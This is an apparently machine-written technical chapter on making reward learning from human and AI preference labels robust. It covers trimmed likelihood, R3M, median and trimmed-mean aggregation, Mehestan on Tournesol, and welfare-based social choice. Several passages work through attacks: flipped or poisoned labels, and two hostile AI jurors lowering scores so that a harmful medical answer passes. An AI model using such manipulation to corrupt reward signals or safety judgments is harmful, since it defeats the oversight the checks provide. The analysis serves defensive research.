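An ordinary fit is vulnerable to corrupted labels because a label affects the scores more when the model gives it a lower probability. Let $\Delta$ be the score gap in favor of the output that the rater preferred. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the model's probability for the label. This size is 0.05 for a label with a probability of 95% and 0.95 for a label with a probability of 5%, so one wrong label on a clear pair can cancel the effect of 19 correct ones.

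Trimmed maximum likelihood removes the least likely labels from the fit. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a paper first posted in 2024, assume that an attacker inspects all $N$ comparisons and changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of them, including the outputs as well as the labels. Their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \max_{S:\,|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

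It chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ and the set $S$ of comparisons to keep so that the kept comparisons are as probable as possible. Searching every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between two easier problems:

1. Start with all reward parameters at zero.
2. Compute the probability of each recorded label under the current parameters, and keep the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons with the highest probabilities.
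3. Fit the parameters again to the kept comparisons only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood improves by less than $\varepsilon^2$.

Neither step can make the objective worse, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best solution. If the attacker may also have changed the outputs, the developers first rescale the features and filter out comparisons with extreme values.

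Suppose 100 honest labels on a pair would favor A over B by 70:30, a reward gap of 0.85, and an attacker reverses ten of the 70. The pooled fit is then based on a 60:40 split and returns a gap of 0.41. Trimming with $\varepsilon = 10\%$ drops ten labels from the losing side, which leaves 60:30 and a gap of 0.69, much closer to the truth. But if nobody had attacked, trimming would have turned 70:30 into 70:20 and overstated the gap at 1.25, because it always removes its quota, even when the only labels to remove are honest disagreement. Trimming can also make an attack worse on close pairs. If the honest split is 55:45 for A and the attacker reverses ten of A's labels, B leads by 55:45. Trimming then drops ten more labels for A and widens the gap in B's favor from 0.20 to 0.45.

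The guarantee covers the reward parameters as a whole, not each pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and a constant $C$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\| \le C\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}\,\exp\!\Big(2L+\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{2\delta\varepsilon}}\Big),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the true parameters and $L$ limits the size of the features. For small $\varepsilon$, the error is almost proportional to the contamination. More data doesn't remove it, since the attacker's share grows along with the dataset. The result rests on four assumptions:

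- The developers know $\varepsilon$, or at least an upper limit on it.
- The true reward is linear in features that the developers already have.
- The comparisons cover every direction in feature space. The number $\xi$ measures coverage in the worst-covered direction, and it must be at least $5\varepsilon$.
- The dataset is large, with a number of comparisons at least of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

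Full coverage is a strong assumption, so Mandal and colleagues also prove results under weaker conditions that require the data to cover only the situations a good policy would reach. Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for a more elaborate algorithm under a different coverage condition. Leaving constants aside, 1% contamination gives a shortfall of 0.32 or 0.1, compared with about 0.01 under full coverage. Their experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world with linear rewards, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

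### R3M: an offset for each comparison

Bukharin and colleagues keep every comparison but let the model explain some of them away. Their method, R3M, adds an offset $\delta_i$ to the score gap of comparison $i$ and charges a price for using it. For each comparison, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|.$$

The penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the offset (an L1 penalty), which tends to leave most offsets at exactly zero.

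Consider a small positive offset. It makes the recorded label more probable, which lowers the first term at a rate of $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$, and it raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. The offset therefore leaves zero only if $1-\sigma(\Delta_i) > \lambda$, that is, if the model gives the recorded label a probability below $1-\lambda$. It then grows until the probability including the offset reaches $1-\lambda$ exactly, so

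$$\delta_i=\max\big\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-\Delta_i,\ 0\big\}.$$

A negative offset would make the label less probable and cost a penalty as well, so the fit never uses one.

The same calculation gives the cap on a label's pull. Once the offset is positive, the slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta_i$ has size $1-\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)$, which equals $\lambda$. A label's pull is thus

$$\min\{1-\sigma(\Delta_i),\ \lambda\}.$$

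With $\lambda=0.5$, a label with a probability of 5% pulls with strength 0.5 instead of 0.95, while a label with a probability of 80% pulls with strength 0.2 as before. Lowering $\lambda$ tightens the cap but applies it to more labels. At $\lambda=0.1$, the cap affects every label with a probability below 90%, including many that match the model's prediction. Like trimming, the cap exaggerates majorities. With $\lambda=0.5$, a 60:40 split gives a gap of 0.69 instead of 0.41.

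During training, developers compute the offsets from the formula, update the reward model by one gradient step, and repeat. The offsets add almost no computation.

The theorem for R3M concerns a simplified case, in which each of $m$ combinations of prompt and output has its own reward. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that at most $s$ of the $n$ comparisons have a non-zero true offset, and that none of these offsets exceeds a fixed size. With high probability, the average squared error in the fitted reward gaps is then at most a constant times

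$$\frac{s+m}{n}.$$

If the number of outliers $s$ grows more slowly than the sample size $n$, the error goes to zero. If $s$ is no larger than $m$, the bound is of the same order as for clean data. But if a fixed share of labels is wrong, $s/n$ stays constant, so the bound does not go to zero.

The theorem does not show an advantage for R3M, because it sets the penalty to a value equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the formulas above. A label's pull on the fit is always below 1, so at that setting the cap never applies and every offset stays at zero. R3M then reduces to the ordinary fit with bounded rewards, so the guarantee holds equally well without R3M. Evidence for the method has to come from the experiments, in which Bukharin and colleagues tuned $\lambda$.

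They compared R3M with the ordinary fit on three simulated robots under three kinds of error. One kind fell mostly on close pairs, another came from judging only the end of each clip, and the third reversed the clearest pairs. R3M did better in 26 of 27 conditions, often by less than the variation between runs. The results for reversals of the clearest pairs, as a share of the return from training on the true reward, were:

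| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah: ordinary fit | HalfCheetah: R3M | Ant: ordinary fit | Ant: R3M | Hopper: ordinary fit | Hopper: R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% | 90% | 88% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| 12.5% | 84% | 87% | 75% | 82% | 15% | 19% |
| 25% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 26% | 8% | 16% |

R3M reduced the damage at 25% noise, but none of the robots learned to perform well. The gains were largest when the errors were on close pairs, where Hopper's return rose from 36% to 65% at the highest noise level.

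Bukharin and colleagues also added the offsets to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two public datasets, without adding any errors to the labels. An AI judge compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. With the offsets, the win rate rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so these gains are promising but not decisive. On summaries, a simpler method that trained once, discarded doubtful pairs and trained again did slightly better, at 62.6%, but used twice the computation.

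R3M gave a non-zero offset to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on directing human effort to the labels that need it most, used versions of the same two datasets and reversed every label that a reward model disagreed with, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. DPO trained on the reversed labels beat DPO trained on the originals. R3M also improved the results, though it changed far fewer dialogue labels, so a developer can't simply take the value of $\varepsilon$ needed for trimming from the data.

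### Later methods

R3M limits the pull of an unlikely label, but other methods reduce it towards zero. Suppose that comparison $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of being recorded the wrong way round. The probability of the recorded label is then

$$(1-q_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_i)+q_i\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big).$$

Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to setting $q_i$ to 5% for every comparison. With that value, a label that contradicts a score gap of 6 contributes a gradient of size 0.04 with respect to the gap, compared with almost 1 in an ordinary fit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the item and derives matching losses for reward models and for DPO. This suits errors that cluster on difficult items, but the method must learn from the same labels both which output is better and how often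 raters get it wrong.

Yang and colleagues argue that earlier robust methods mainly address random noise or shifts in the data. Their defence against deliberate flips does not consider how likely each label is. They study a simplified form of DPO in which the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to a normalising term. Reversing a comparison then shifts its gradient by an amount that is proportional to the difference between the two outputs' features and does not depend on the current parameters. Developers can therefore calculate before training how much damage each reversal could do. The defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version reduces their weight instead.

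The guarantee limits how far any $K$ reversals can move the gradient from its value on clean data. It requires an upper limit on the number of reversals and assumes that the parameters stay within a bounded region during training. Its simplest form is no better than the bound for plain DPO, where $K$ reversals can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest potential shifts, divided by $N$. The bound for Trim-K contains that term and adds others, because removing good comparisons also moves the gradient. Yang and colleagues say that their theory does not rank the methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the reversals fell on the comparisons it removes.

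Theory has advanced less for the neural networks that developers use. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend trimmed likelihood to several agents with separate rewards and obtain similar rates, again for linear rewards. They know of no maximum-likelihood method with a guarantee against corruption beyond generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

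### One biased rater, one topic

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern medication. One rater labelled all 300 and always preferred the more confident answer, which was worse in 180 pairs. Raters on other topics are honest but choose the better answer only about 73% of the time.

A flexible reward model can fit the 300 medication labels by giving confident answers a high score on that topic. No other label on the topic contradicts them, so each may end up with a probability of, say, 95%. About a quarter of the 9,700 other labels disagree with the model's ranking and have probabilities below 50%. If developers trim the least probable 3% of labels, which is the biased rater's exact share, they remove 300 of those honest labels and keep every biased one. R3M with $\lambda=0.5$ gives the biased labels no offset and reduces the influence of the honest labels that disagree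 with the model's ranking.

This case breaks the assumptions of both guarantees, so it doesn't contradict either. With features scaled so that $L=1$, a feature that appears only in medication comparisons has coverage of at most 3%, while trimmed likelihood requires at least $5\varepsilon$, or 15%. R3M requires the share of outliers to shrink as the dataset grows, but that share stays fixed if the same rater keeps labelling the topic.

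A less flexible reward model might do better. If it had to use one weight for confidence across all topics, the honest labels elsewhere could make the medication labels look unlikely, and both methods might then give the medication labels less influence. But the same model would also suppress correct labels if confidence did deserve a different weight in medical answers. As with the zealot and the saboteur, the labels alone can't distinguish a rater who is biased on this topic from an accurate rater in a world where confident answers are better, so any algorithm that receives only the labels will be wrong in one of the two cases.

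If the dataset recorded who gave each label, counting the labels from each rater would show that the whole topic depended on one person. Developers could then limit that person's weight, look for the same habit in their other labels, or ask someone else to judge some of the items. Hosseini and colleagues fit a trust parameter for each rater. The parameter can become negative, which reverses the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong. They point out that methods working on individual labels can't recover useful information from such a rater this way.

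Recording the rater's name would not be enough on its own if this rater had labelled nothing else. The fit depends on trust multiplied by the reward gap, so positive trust with one set of rewards fits the 300 labels as well as negative trust with the opposite rewards. Overlap, where several raters judge the same item, could help separate the two explanations. If a careful second rater judged 50 of the medication pairs, they would disagree with the first on about 30. Developers would then know that the topic had a problem, but they would still have to find out which rater was right.

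## Combining ratings by mean, median, trimmed mean or minimum

When several raters have judged the same item, developers can use an *aggregation rule* to combine the raters' labels, scores or fitted rewards into one. The rule determines how far a faulty rater can move the result and how much accuracy the developers lose when every rater is honest.

### Four rules and their breakdown points

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of raters. The median is the middle score, or the midpoint of the two middle scores if the number of raters is even. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The minimum is the lowest score, which suits developers who want to reject an output if any rater objects to it.

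Suppose three honest raters give an output 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and two hostile raters give it 10. The mean of the five scores is 7 and the median is 6. Dropping one score at each end leaves 5, 6 and 10, so the trimmed mean is also 7, because one of the hostile scores remains. The minimum stays at 4.

Other attacks would hurt the other rules more. If one of the honest raters also turned hostile and gave a 10, the median would rise to 10. If just one hostile rater gave a 0, the minimum would fall to 0.

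The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of arbitrary inputs that can move the result without limit. It comes from robust statistics, a field that *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces to work by Peter Huber in 1964 and Frank Hampel in 1968. To see it in the example, remove the upper limit of 10 and let both hostile raters give 1,000:

| Rule | Honest scores only | With two scores of 10 | With two scores of 1,000 | Bad scores out of five that can break it |
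|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 403 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 7 | 337 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A single bad score can move the mean of $n$ scores without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. A trimmed mean that drops $m$ scores at each end has a breakdown point of $(m+1)/n$, as *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* explains. The median's breakdown point is about one half in a large panel. The minimum's is $1/n$, because a single rater can lower it without limit. Raising it without limit would take the whole panel, so the minimum protects well against hostile raters who give inflated scores, but it also gives every rater a veto.

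No rule can have a breakdown point above one half if it treats raters alike and if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result. Suppose half the raters give scores around 5 and the other half give the same scores plus 1,000. Nothing in the scores shows which half is honest. A rule can escape this limit by ignoring the raters. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a rule that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1, so a high breakdown point is worth little on its own.

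The breakdown point also overstates how vulnerable the mean is on a bounded scale. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, one of five raters can move the mean by at most 2 points, and one of 100 by at most 0.1. Fitted rewards have no such bounds, so the breakdown point matters more when developers combine them.

A second measure, the *influence function*, describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a given value. For the mean, this effect grows in proportion to the bad score's distance from the mean, but for the median it levels off, so a score of 1,000 has the same effect as a score of 10. R3M follows the same principle by limiting the effect of an unlikely label.

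### What the median guarantees

As long as faulty raters are a minority, the median lies between the lowest and the highest honest score. If the median were above every honest score, more than half of all scores would lie below it, but by definition at most half can. The same argument shows that the median can't be below every honest score.

The median of the whole panel need not equal the honest median. In the example, the honest median is 5, and the two hostile raters moved the result to 6, the top of the honest range. In a large panel, if a share $\varepsilon$ of raters is hostile and they all give very high scores, the result is the honest score at the quantile

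$$\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With 10% of raters hostile, this is the 56th percentile of honest scores instead of the 50th. With 40% hostile, it is the 83rd.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the median. Five AI models served as jurors, scoring answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm. An answer counted as critical if its median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. The paper claims that if at most two jurors are unreliable, the median equals that of the three reliable ones, and that two bad jurors therefore can't corrupt the verdict.

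One of their cases shows how two jurors could do so. Five jurors scored the informational harm in an answer about a girl with a fever as 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The median was 0.6, so the answer was critical. If a hostile developer controlled two of the jurors and replaced one of the 0.6 scores and the 0.7 with zeros, the median would fall to 0.3. No other kind of harm scored above 0.2, so the answer would pass, even though the median of the other three jurors' scores is 0.5, which is still critical.

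The guarantee is also weak when honest raters are far apart. Suppose five honest raters give an output 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9. If one of the raters who gave a 1 switches to 9, the median jumps from 1 to 9, while the mean rises only from 4.2 to 5.8. The median limits the effect of a score outside the honest range, but when that range is wide, a change within it can move the median much more than the mean. This matters for preference data, where raters often split for reasons other than error. The scores alone also can't show whether a rater far from the others is faulty or has noticed something they missed.

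### The price when every rater is honest

A rule that ignores extreme scores also ignores information from honest raters. Suppose each rater's score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With five raters, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.45 for the mean, 0.48 for the trimmed mean and 0.54 for the median. The median of five raters is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 3.5, and the trimmed mean of five is about as accurate as the mean of 4.4. In large panels, matching the mean's accuracy with the median takes 57% more raters.

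The minimum is far less accurate, because it is biased downwards and the bias grows with the number of raters. On average it lies 0.56 below the true quality with two raters, 1.16 below with five and 2.5 below with 100. The minimum therefore penalises outputs that more people have rated, even when all the outputs are equally good.

More raters can reduce the random error of a median, but they don't make it estimate the same thing as a mean. In the earlier panel, 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer B by 10. If they report these strengths honestly, the mean favours B but the median favours A. The median would still favour A if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units. This insensitivity is also why raters have little to gain by exaggerating when the median is used.

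### A test on AI raters under attack

Even without an attacker, a panel can contain a bad rater, and the median may then be more accurate than the mean. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. They work at DGrid AI, which designs networks that pay independent operators to run language models. *Proof of quality* is a method for setting that pay. Several small AI models score each output, the network combines their scores, and the operator earns more for a higher combined score.

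Five language models each answered 200 reading-comprehension questions and summarised 200 news articles, producing 2,000 outputs. Five AI raters then scored how similar each output was to a reference answer. The researchers measured an output's true quality by its word overlap with the reference, which is a crude measure for summaries. Raters in a live network would have a harder task because they would have no reference answers.

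One rater's scores were close to backwards, with a correlation of −0.49 with true quality overall and −0.64 on the questions. The best rater's correlation was 0.75. With all five raters and no attack, the mean had a correlation of 0.58 with true quality, the trimmed mean 0.73 and the median 0.75. The advantage over the mean came mostly from the questions, where the median's correlation was 0.87 and the mean's was 0.74. On summaries, where the backwards rater's scores were uninformative, all three rules had correlations between 0.51 and 0.55.

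For the attacks, the researchers simulated 5,000 jobs per setting, drew three of the five raters for each job and made a share of the five hostile. Hostile raters added random noise to their scores, raised them by a fixed amount (boosting), lowered them by a fixed amount (sabotage) or made occasional larger changes in a random direction. The fourth rule in the comparison was a weighted mean, in which raters who stay close to the panel's result gain weight over time. With four of the five raters hostile, the average reward to the operators changed as follows:

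| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did worse than the mean under both coordinated attacks. With four hostile raters out of five, any three drawn include at least two hostile ones, so hostile raters can control the median. The mean still gives some weight to the honest rater when that rater is drawn. The median did better against noise and occasional changes, but these attacks barely changed payments under any of the rules. The figures measure payments rather than accuracy, so a small change doesn't prove that the network was still paying for the right outputs.

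The columns for the median and the trimmed mean are identical because, with a panel of three, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and leaves only the median.

Drawing three of the five raters for each job creates another weakness. If two of the five are hostile, the full panel has an honest majority, but 30% of draws include both hostile raters, who then control the median. A guarantee for the panel therefore holds for a job only if most of the raters drawn for it are honest.

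The adaptive weights made almost no difference, and the update formula explains why. After each job, a rater's weight changes by the factor

$$1+\lambda\,(0.5-d),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the rater's score and the panel's result, as a fraction of the whole scale, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. A rater loses weight only by missing the result by more than half the scale. Even the rater with the largest average deviation in the run without attacks missed by only 0.21, so nearly everyone's weight tended to rise until it reached the cap. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a second one, which is that the weights depend on agreement with a result that the weights themselves help to set.

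In a follow-up, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the same group tried to improve the scores before combining them. They merged five kinds of signal, such as similarity in meaning, text structure and agreement between raters. The merged score had a correlation of 0.51 with true quality, well below that of the plain median. Two of the signals were negatively correlated with quality, including agreement between raters, at −0.38. Dropping those two raised the correlation to 0.76, but the researchers chose which signals to drop using the same data on which they reported the gain. They conclude that robust aggregation can't fully repair a systematically wrong signal. The same goes for errors that most of the raters share.

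### Labels, scores, fitted rewards and policies

Developers can combine raters at several stages of training, and the same rule can give different answers at each.

The earliest stage at which ratings can be combined is the *labels*. For a choice between A and B, the mean of the labels is the share of raters who chose A, and the median is the majority's choice. Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled labels in effect uses the mean. No label can be extreme, so a hostile rater can gain an advantage only by choosing which pairs to judge or by supplying more labels than others.

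If raters give *scores*, combining them output by output can contradict the majority. Suppose three honest raters give A and B the following scores out of 10:

| Rater | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 9 | 0 |

Two of the three raters prefer B. But A's median score is 5 and B's is 2, so a developer who compares the outputs by median score will choose A.

Another option is to fit a separate *reward model* for each rater and then combine the rewards. This needs a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each rater. It also makes the choice of combining rule more important, because a Bradley-Terry fit gives larger reward gaps to raters who choose more consistently. Suppose nine raters each choose A over B 70% of the time, so each has a fitted gap of 0.85 in favour of A. A tenth rater always chooses B, and a weak penalty on extreme values limits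 that rater's gap to 10 in favour of B. The mean of the ten gaps favours B by 0.24, while the median favours A by 0.85.

Combining the models' rewards is usually safer than combining their parameters. Two neural networks can give the same scores with different parameters, so a network with the average of those parameters may score answers differently from both. Combining parameters can fail even for linear models. Suppose three honest raters' weights on accuracy, clarity and brevity are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The median of each weight is zero, so the combined model gives every answer the same reward, although each rater prefers some answers to others.

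Finally, developers could train one *policy* per rater and combine the policies. The simplest method is to pick one at random for each prompt. A hostile rater in a panel of five would then fully control one response in five on average, with no limit on how bad those responses could be.

### Comparable scales and overlap

A median of scores means little if one rater's 5 is another rater's 8. In the medical jury, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa found that one AI model gave scores of 0, 0.2 or 0.5 in 98.5% of cases, while another used 28 different values. One model's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean, and another's scores for informational harm averaged 0.4 times the mean. The median reduces the effect of these differences, but jurors who tend to score near the middle of the panel supply it more often than the others. A fixed threshold such as 0.4 also means something different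 on each juror's scale.

One remedy is to rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is reasonable if all the raters judged the same outputs, as the five AI raters in the proof-of-quality experiments did, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose one rater sees three good outputs, worth 7, 8 and 9, and another sees three poor ones, worth 1, 2 and 3. After rescaling, the worst good output gets 0 and the best poor one gets 1. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that when raters judge different subsets of the outputs, no reasonable rule that rescales each rater's scores without looking at the other raters' scores can always recover preferences that everyone shares.

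Developers need several raters to score the same outputs. These shared outputs show how the raters' scales relate and give the aggregation rule several scores to combine. If every output has only one rater, the mean, median and minimum all return that rater's score, so a hostile rater completely controls the result for each output they score.

The overlap between raters shrinks quickly as ratings become sparse. If each rater judges a random 10% of the outputs, two raters have about 1% of the outputs in common. Feedback in practice is often sparser than that. A user who clicks a thumbs-up in a private chat is normally the only person who will judge that reply, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

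Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a rater choosing between A and B doesn't use a rating scale. Fitting a reward model to each rater also helps, since the model can predict how that rater would judge outputs that only others have seen. But these predictions are extrapolations and may be poor for a rater with few labels. The fitted models also need a common scale, because a model fitted to a careful rater's choices produces more widely spread rewards than one fitted to a careless rater's.

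### Limiting the influence of each rater

When ratings are sparse, a hostile rater can pick an output that no honest rater has judged, so a guarantee that depends on an honest majority, such as the breakdown point, doesn't protect that output. Allouah and colleagues instead limit each rater's influence. A rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing all of one rater's scores changes the result for any output by at most $L$. A group of $F$ hostile raters can then change a result by at most $F \times L$, however few honest raters there are. Neither the mean nor the median has this property.

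They obtain it by adding a penalty that pulls the median towards zero, the default score for an output without ratings:

$$\arg\min_z\ \frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n |z-\theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is rater $n$'s score. The sum on its own would give the ordinary median. With the penalty, and unless the result falls exactly on someone's score, the solution satisfies

$$z = L \times (\text{number of scores above } z - \text{number below } z).$$

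A rater who is alone on an output can therefore move it from 0 to $L$ at most, even with a score of 1,000.

This protection can also keep the result far below every score when there are few raters. With $L=0.1$, the scores 4, 5, 6, 10 and 10 give only 0.5, because five raters can't move the result any further. With $L=1$ the result is 4, and with $L=10$ it is 6, the ordinary median. For an output to reach 5 with $L=0.1$, 50 more raters must score it above 5 than below 5.

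The penalised median is the last step of a longer method called Mehestan, which first puts the raters on a common scale:

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of raters, compare the gaps between outputs that both have scored. The ratio of the gaps is one rater's vote on how much to stretch the other's scale. Combine these votes with a mean that limits each rater's influence.
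3. Use the outputs they share in the same way to decide how far to shift each rater's scores up or down.
4. Take the penalised median of the adjusted scores for each output.

Suppose that four outputs have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and that all raters agree on these values. Half the raters judge only the first three outputs and score them −3, −2 and 0 on their own scale. The other half judge only the last three and score them 0, 4 and 6. Stretching turns the first group's scores into 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 2/3 and 1. Both groups scored the second and third outputs, and both now place them 2/3 apart, so the scales already match. But the second group's scores for these two outputs are 1/3 lower. After the method removes that difference, the four outputs score 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, and the gaps between them are in the same proportions as the gaps between the true values.

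Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if every two raters share at least two outputs to which each gives different scores, and if each output has more than

$$N_0=\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap in true value}}{\text{smallest gap in true value}}\right)^2$$

raters. In the four-output example, the gaps range from 1 to 4, so with $L=0.1$ the theorem asks for 1,280 raters per output. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the formula shows the trade-off: halving each rater's influence doubles the number of raters that the guarantee requires. The researchers leave open whether a better method could avoid this. They also conjecture that no resilient rule can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

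Mehestan was tested in simulations with 150 raters and 300 outputs. It recovered the true scores when ratings were fairly dense, while stretching each rater's scores separately and taking ordinary medians did not. With very few ratings, Mehestan did worse than this simpler method because too few raters had outputs in common. In the test with hostile raters, each honest rater scored about 8% of the outputs, or 24, so two honest raters shared about two outputs on average. The hostile raters scored every output, and all gave the same random scores. Setting the limit $L$ to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly without an attack and improved it considerably with one. Without the limit, the hostile raters could distort the step that matches the raters' scales.

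A version of this method runs on Tournesol, a public website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and was revised after it went live in September 2023. By then, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. The average video thus appeared in about 11 comparisons, some possibly by the same person. Most users have too few videos in common with others to match scales directly, so the site takes the 100 most active users above a minimum level of trust and adjusts everyone else's scale to theirs.

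Tournesol also replaces the median with a 20% quantile, a compromise between the median and the minimum. A video scores well only if most of its raters rate it highly, so one that half the users love and half detest gets a low score. With this quantile and no limit on each user's influence, hostile raters would need about 80% of the votes on a video to raise its score at will, but only about 20% to lower it.

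With Tournesol's setting of $L=0.1$, one fully trusted user can move a neutral video by at most about 10 points on the site's displayed scale, which runs from −100 to 100. Ten such users together could move it by up to 71 points. A limit per account doesn't stop someone from gaining influence by opening a thousand accounts. The site therefore gives full trust to users with email addresses from organisations that don't hand them out freely, lets users vouch for one another, and caps the total weight of everyone else. On a video that no trusted user has rated, all the untrusted accounts together have a weight of at most 2, so a thousand fake accounts could move it by about 20 points. In simulations where untrustworthy users gave the reverse of the consensus, Hoang and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the theory, with a small $L$ more accurate when many users were untrustworthy and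 a larger one more accurate when most were honest.

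## Honest minorities and faulty raters

Ten raters score two outputs from 0 to 10. Nine of them give A an 8, the tenth gives A a 0, and all ten give B a 5. A has a mean of 7.2 and a median of 8, so it ranks above B on either measure. A rule that maximises the lowest score selects B, because A's lowest score is 0 and B's is 5.

If the tenth rater is lying, A is the better output. But if A is a recipe containing something the tenth rater is allergic to, B may be better. The scores are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only scores can't distinguish them.

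How much the tenth rater's honesty matters depends on the developers' aim. If the scale of 0 to 10 covers the full range of benefit and harm, A has the higher average even if the tenth rater is honest, so a developer who cares only about the average can ignore the question, but one who cares most about the worst-off person can't. The scale may understate the harm, though, because the lowest score anyone can give is 0. If A's true value to the tenth rater is below −22, B has the higher average.

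Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, offers several ways to resolve such conflicts. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on this theory when they decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it.

### Average welfare

The case for maximising average welfare assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, so a gain to one person can make up for an equal loss to another. It also requires that scores mean the same thing for different people. The obvious objection is that many small gains can then outweigh one severe loss.

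In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate learning preferences from choosing an objective. They record which party (a person or a stakeholder group) gave each comparison, and fit a reward for each party. They then choose a single policy that maximises the average of these rewards, the lowest of them, or their geometric mean, which economists call *Nash welfare*.

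Pooling raters' comparisons can hide a compromise. In one example, half the population values three outputs A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so they don't reveal that B is a compromise. If each group's reward is learned separately, maximizing either Nash welfare or the reward of the worst-off group selects B. Maximizing average welfare still doesn't favor any output, because all three average ½.

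In the ten-rater case, Nash welfare chooses B because a single 0 makes A's geometric mean 0. If the tenth rater had given A a 1, its geometric mean would be 6.5 and A would win. Adding 1 to every score would also make A win, by 7.2 to 6. This is a problem for rewards fitted to comparisons, because they have no natural zero. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Under average welfare, the choice of zero doesn't affect which output wins, but the units do, so a rater whose rewards are twice as large has twice the influence. Doubling one rater's rewards doesn't change the winner under Nash welfare, because it multiplies every output's geometric mean by the same factor.

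Fitting a reward for each party takes more data than fitting one for everybody. Zhong and colleagues reduce the cost by assuming that all parties' rewards are combinations of the same $r$ directions in a space of $d$ features. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the error in each party's reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

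For 1,000 features, 1,000 parties and three shared directions, the first two terms come to about 71, compared with about 1,000 if each party's reward were learned separately. To guard against the remaining error, the method scores each policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

In the ten-rater case, the nine prefer A by a total of 27 points and the tenth can offset only 10, so A has the higher average whatever the tenth reports. Fitted rewards offer less protection. The guarantee assumes honest feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues later proved that one strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. A faulty rater's labels also affect the estimate of the shared directions, and therefore the rewards fitted to everyone else.

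### The worst-off group

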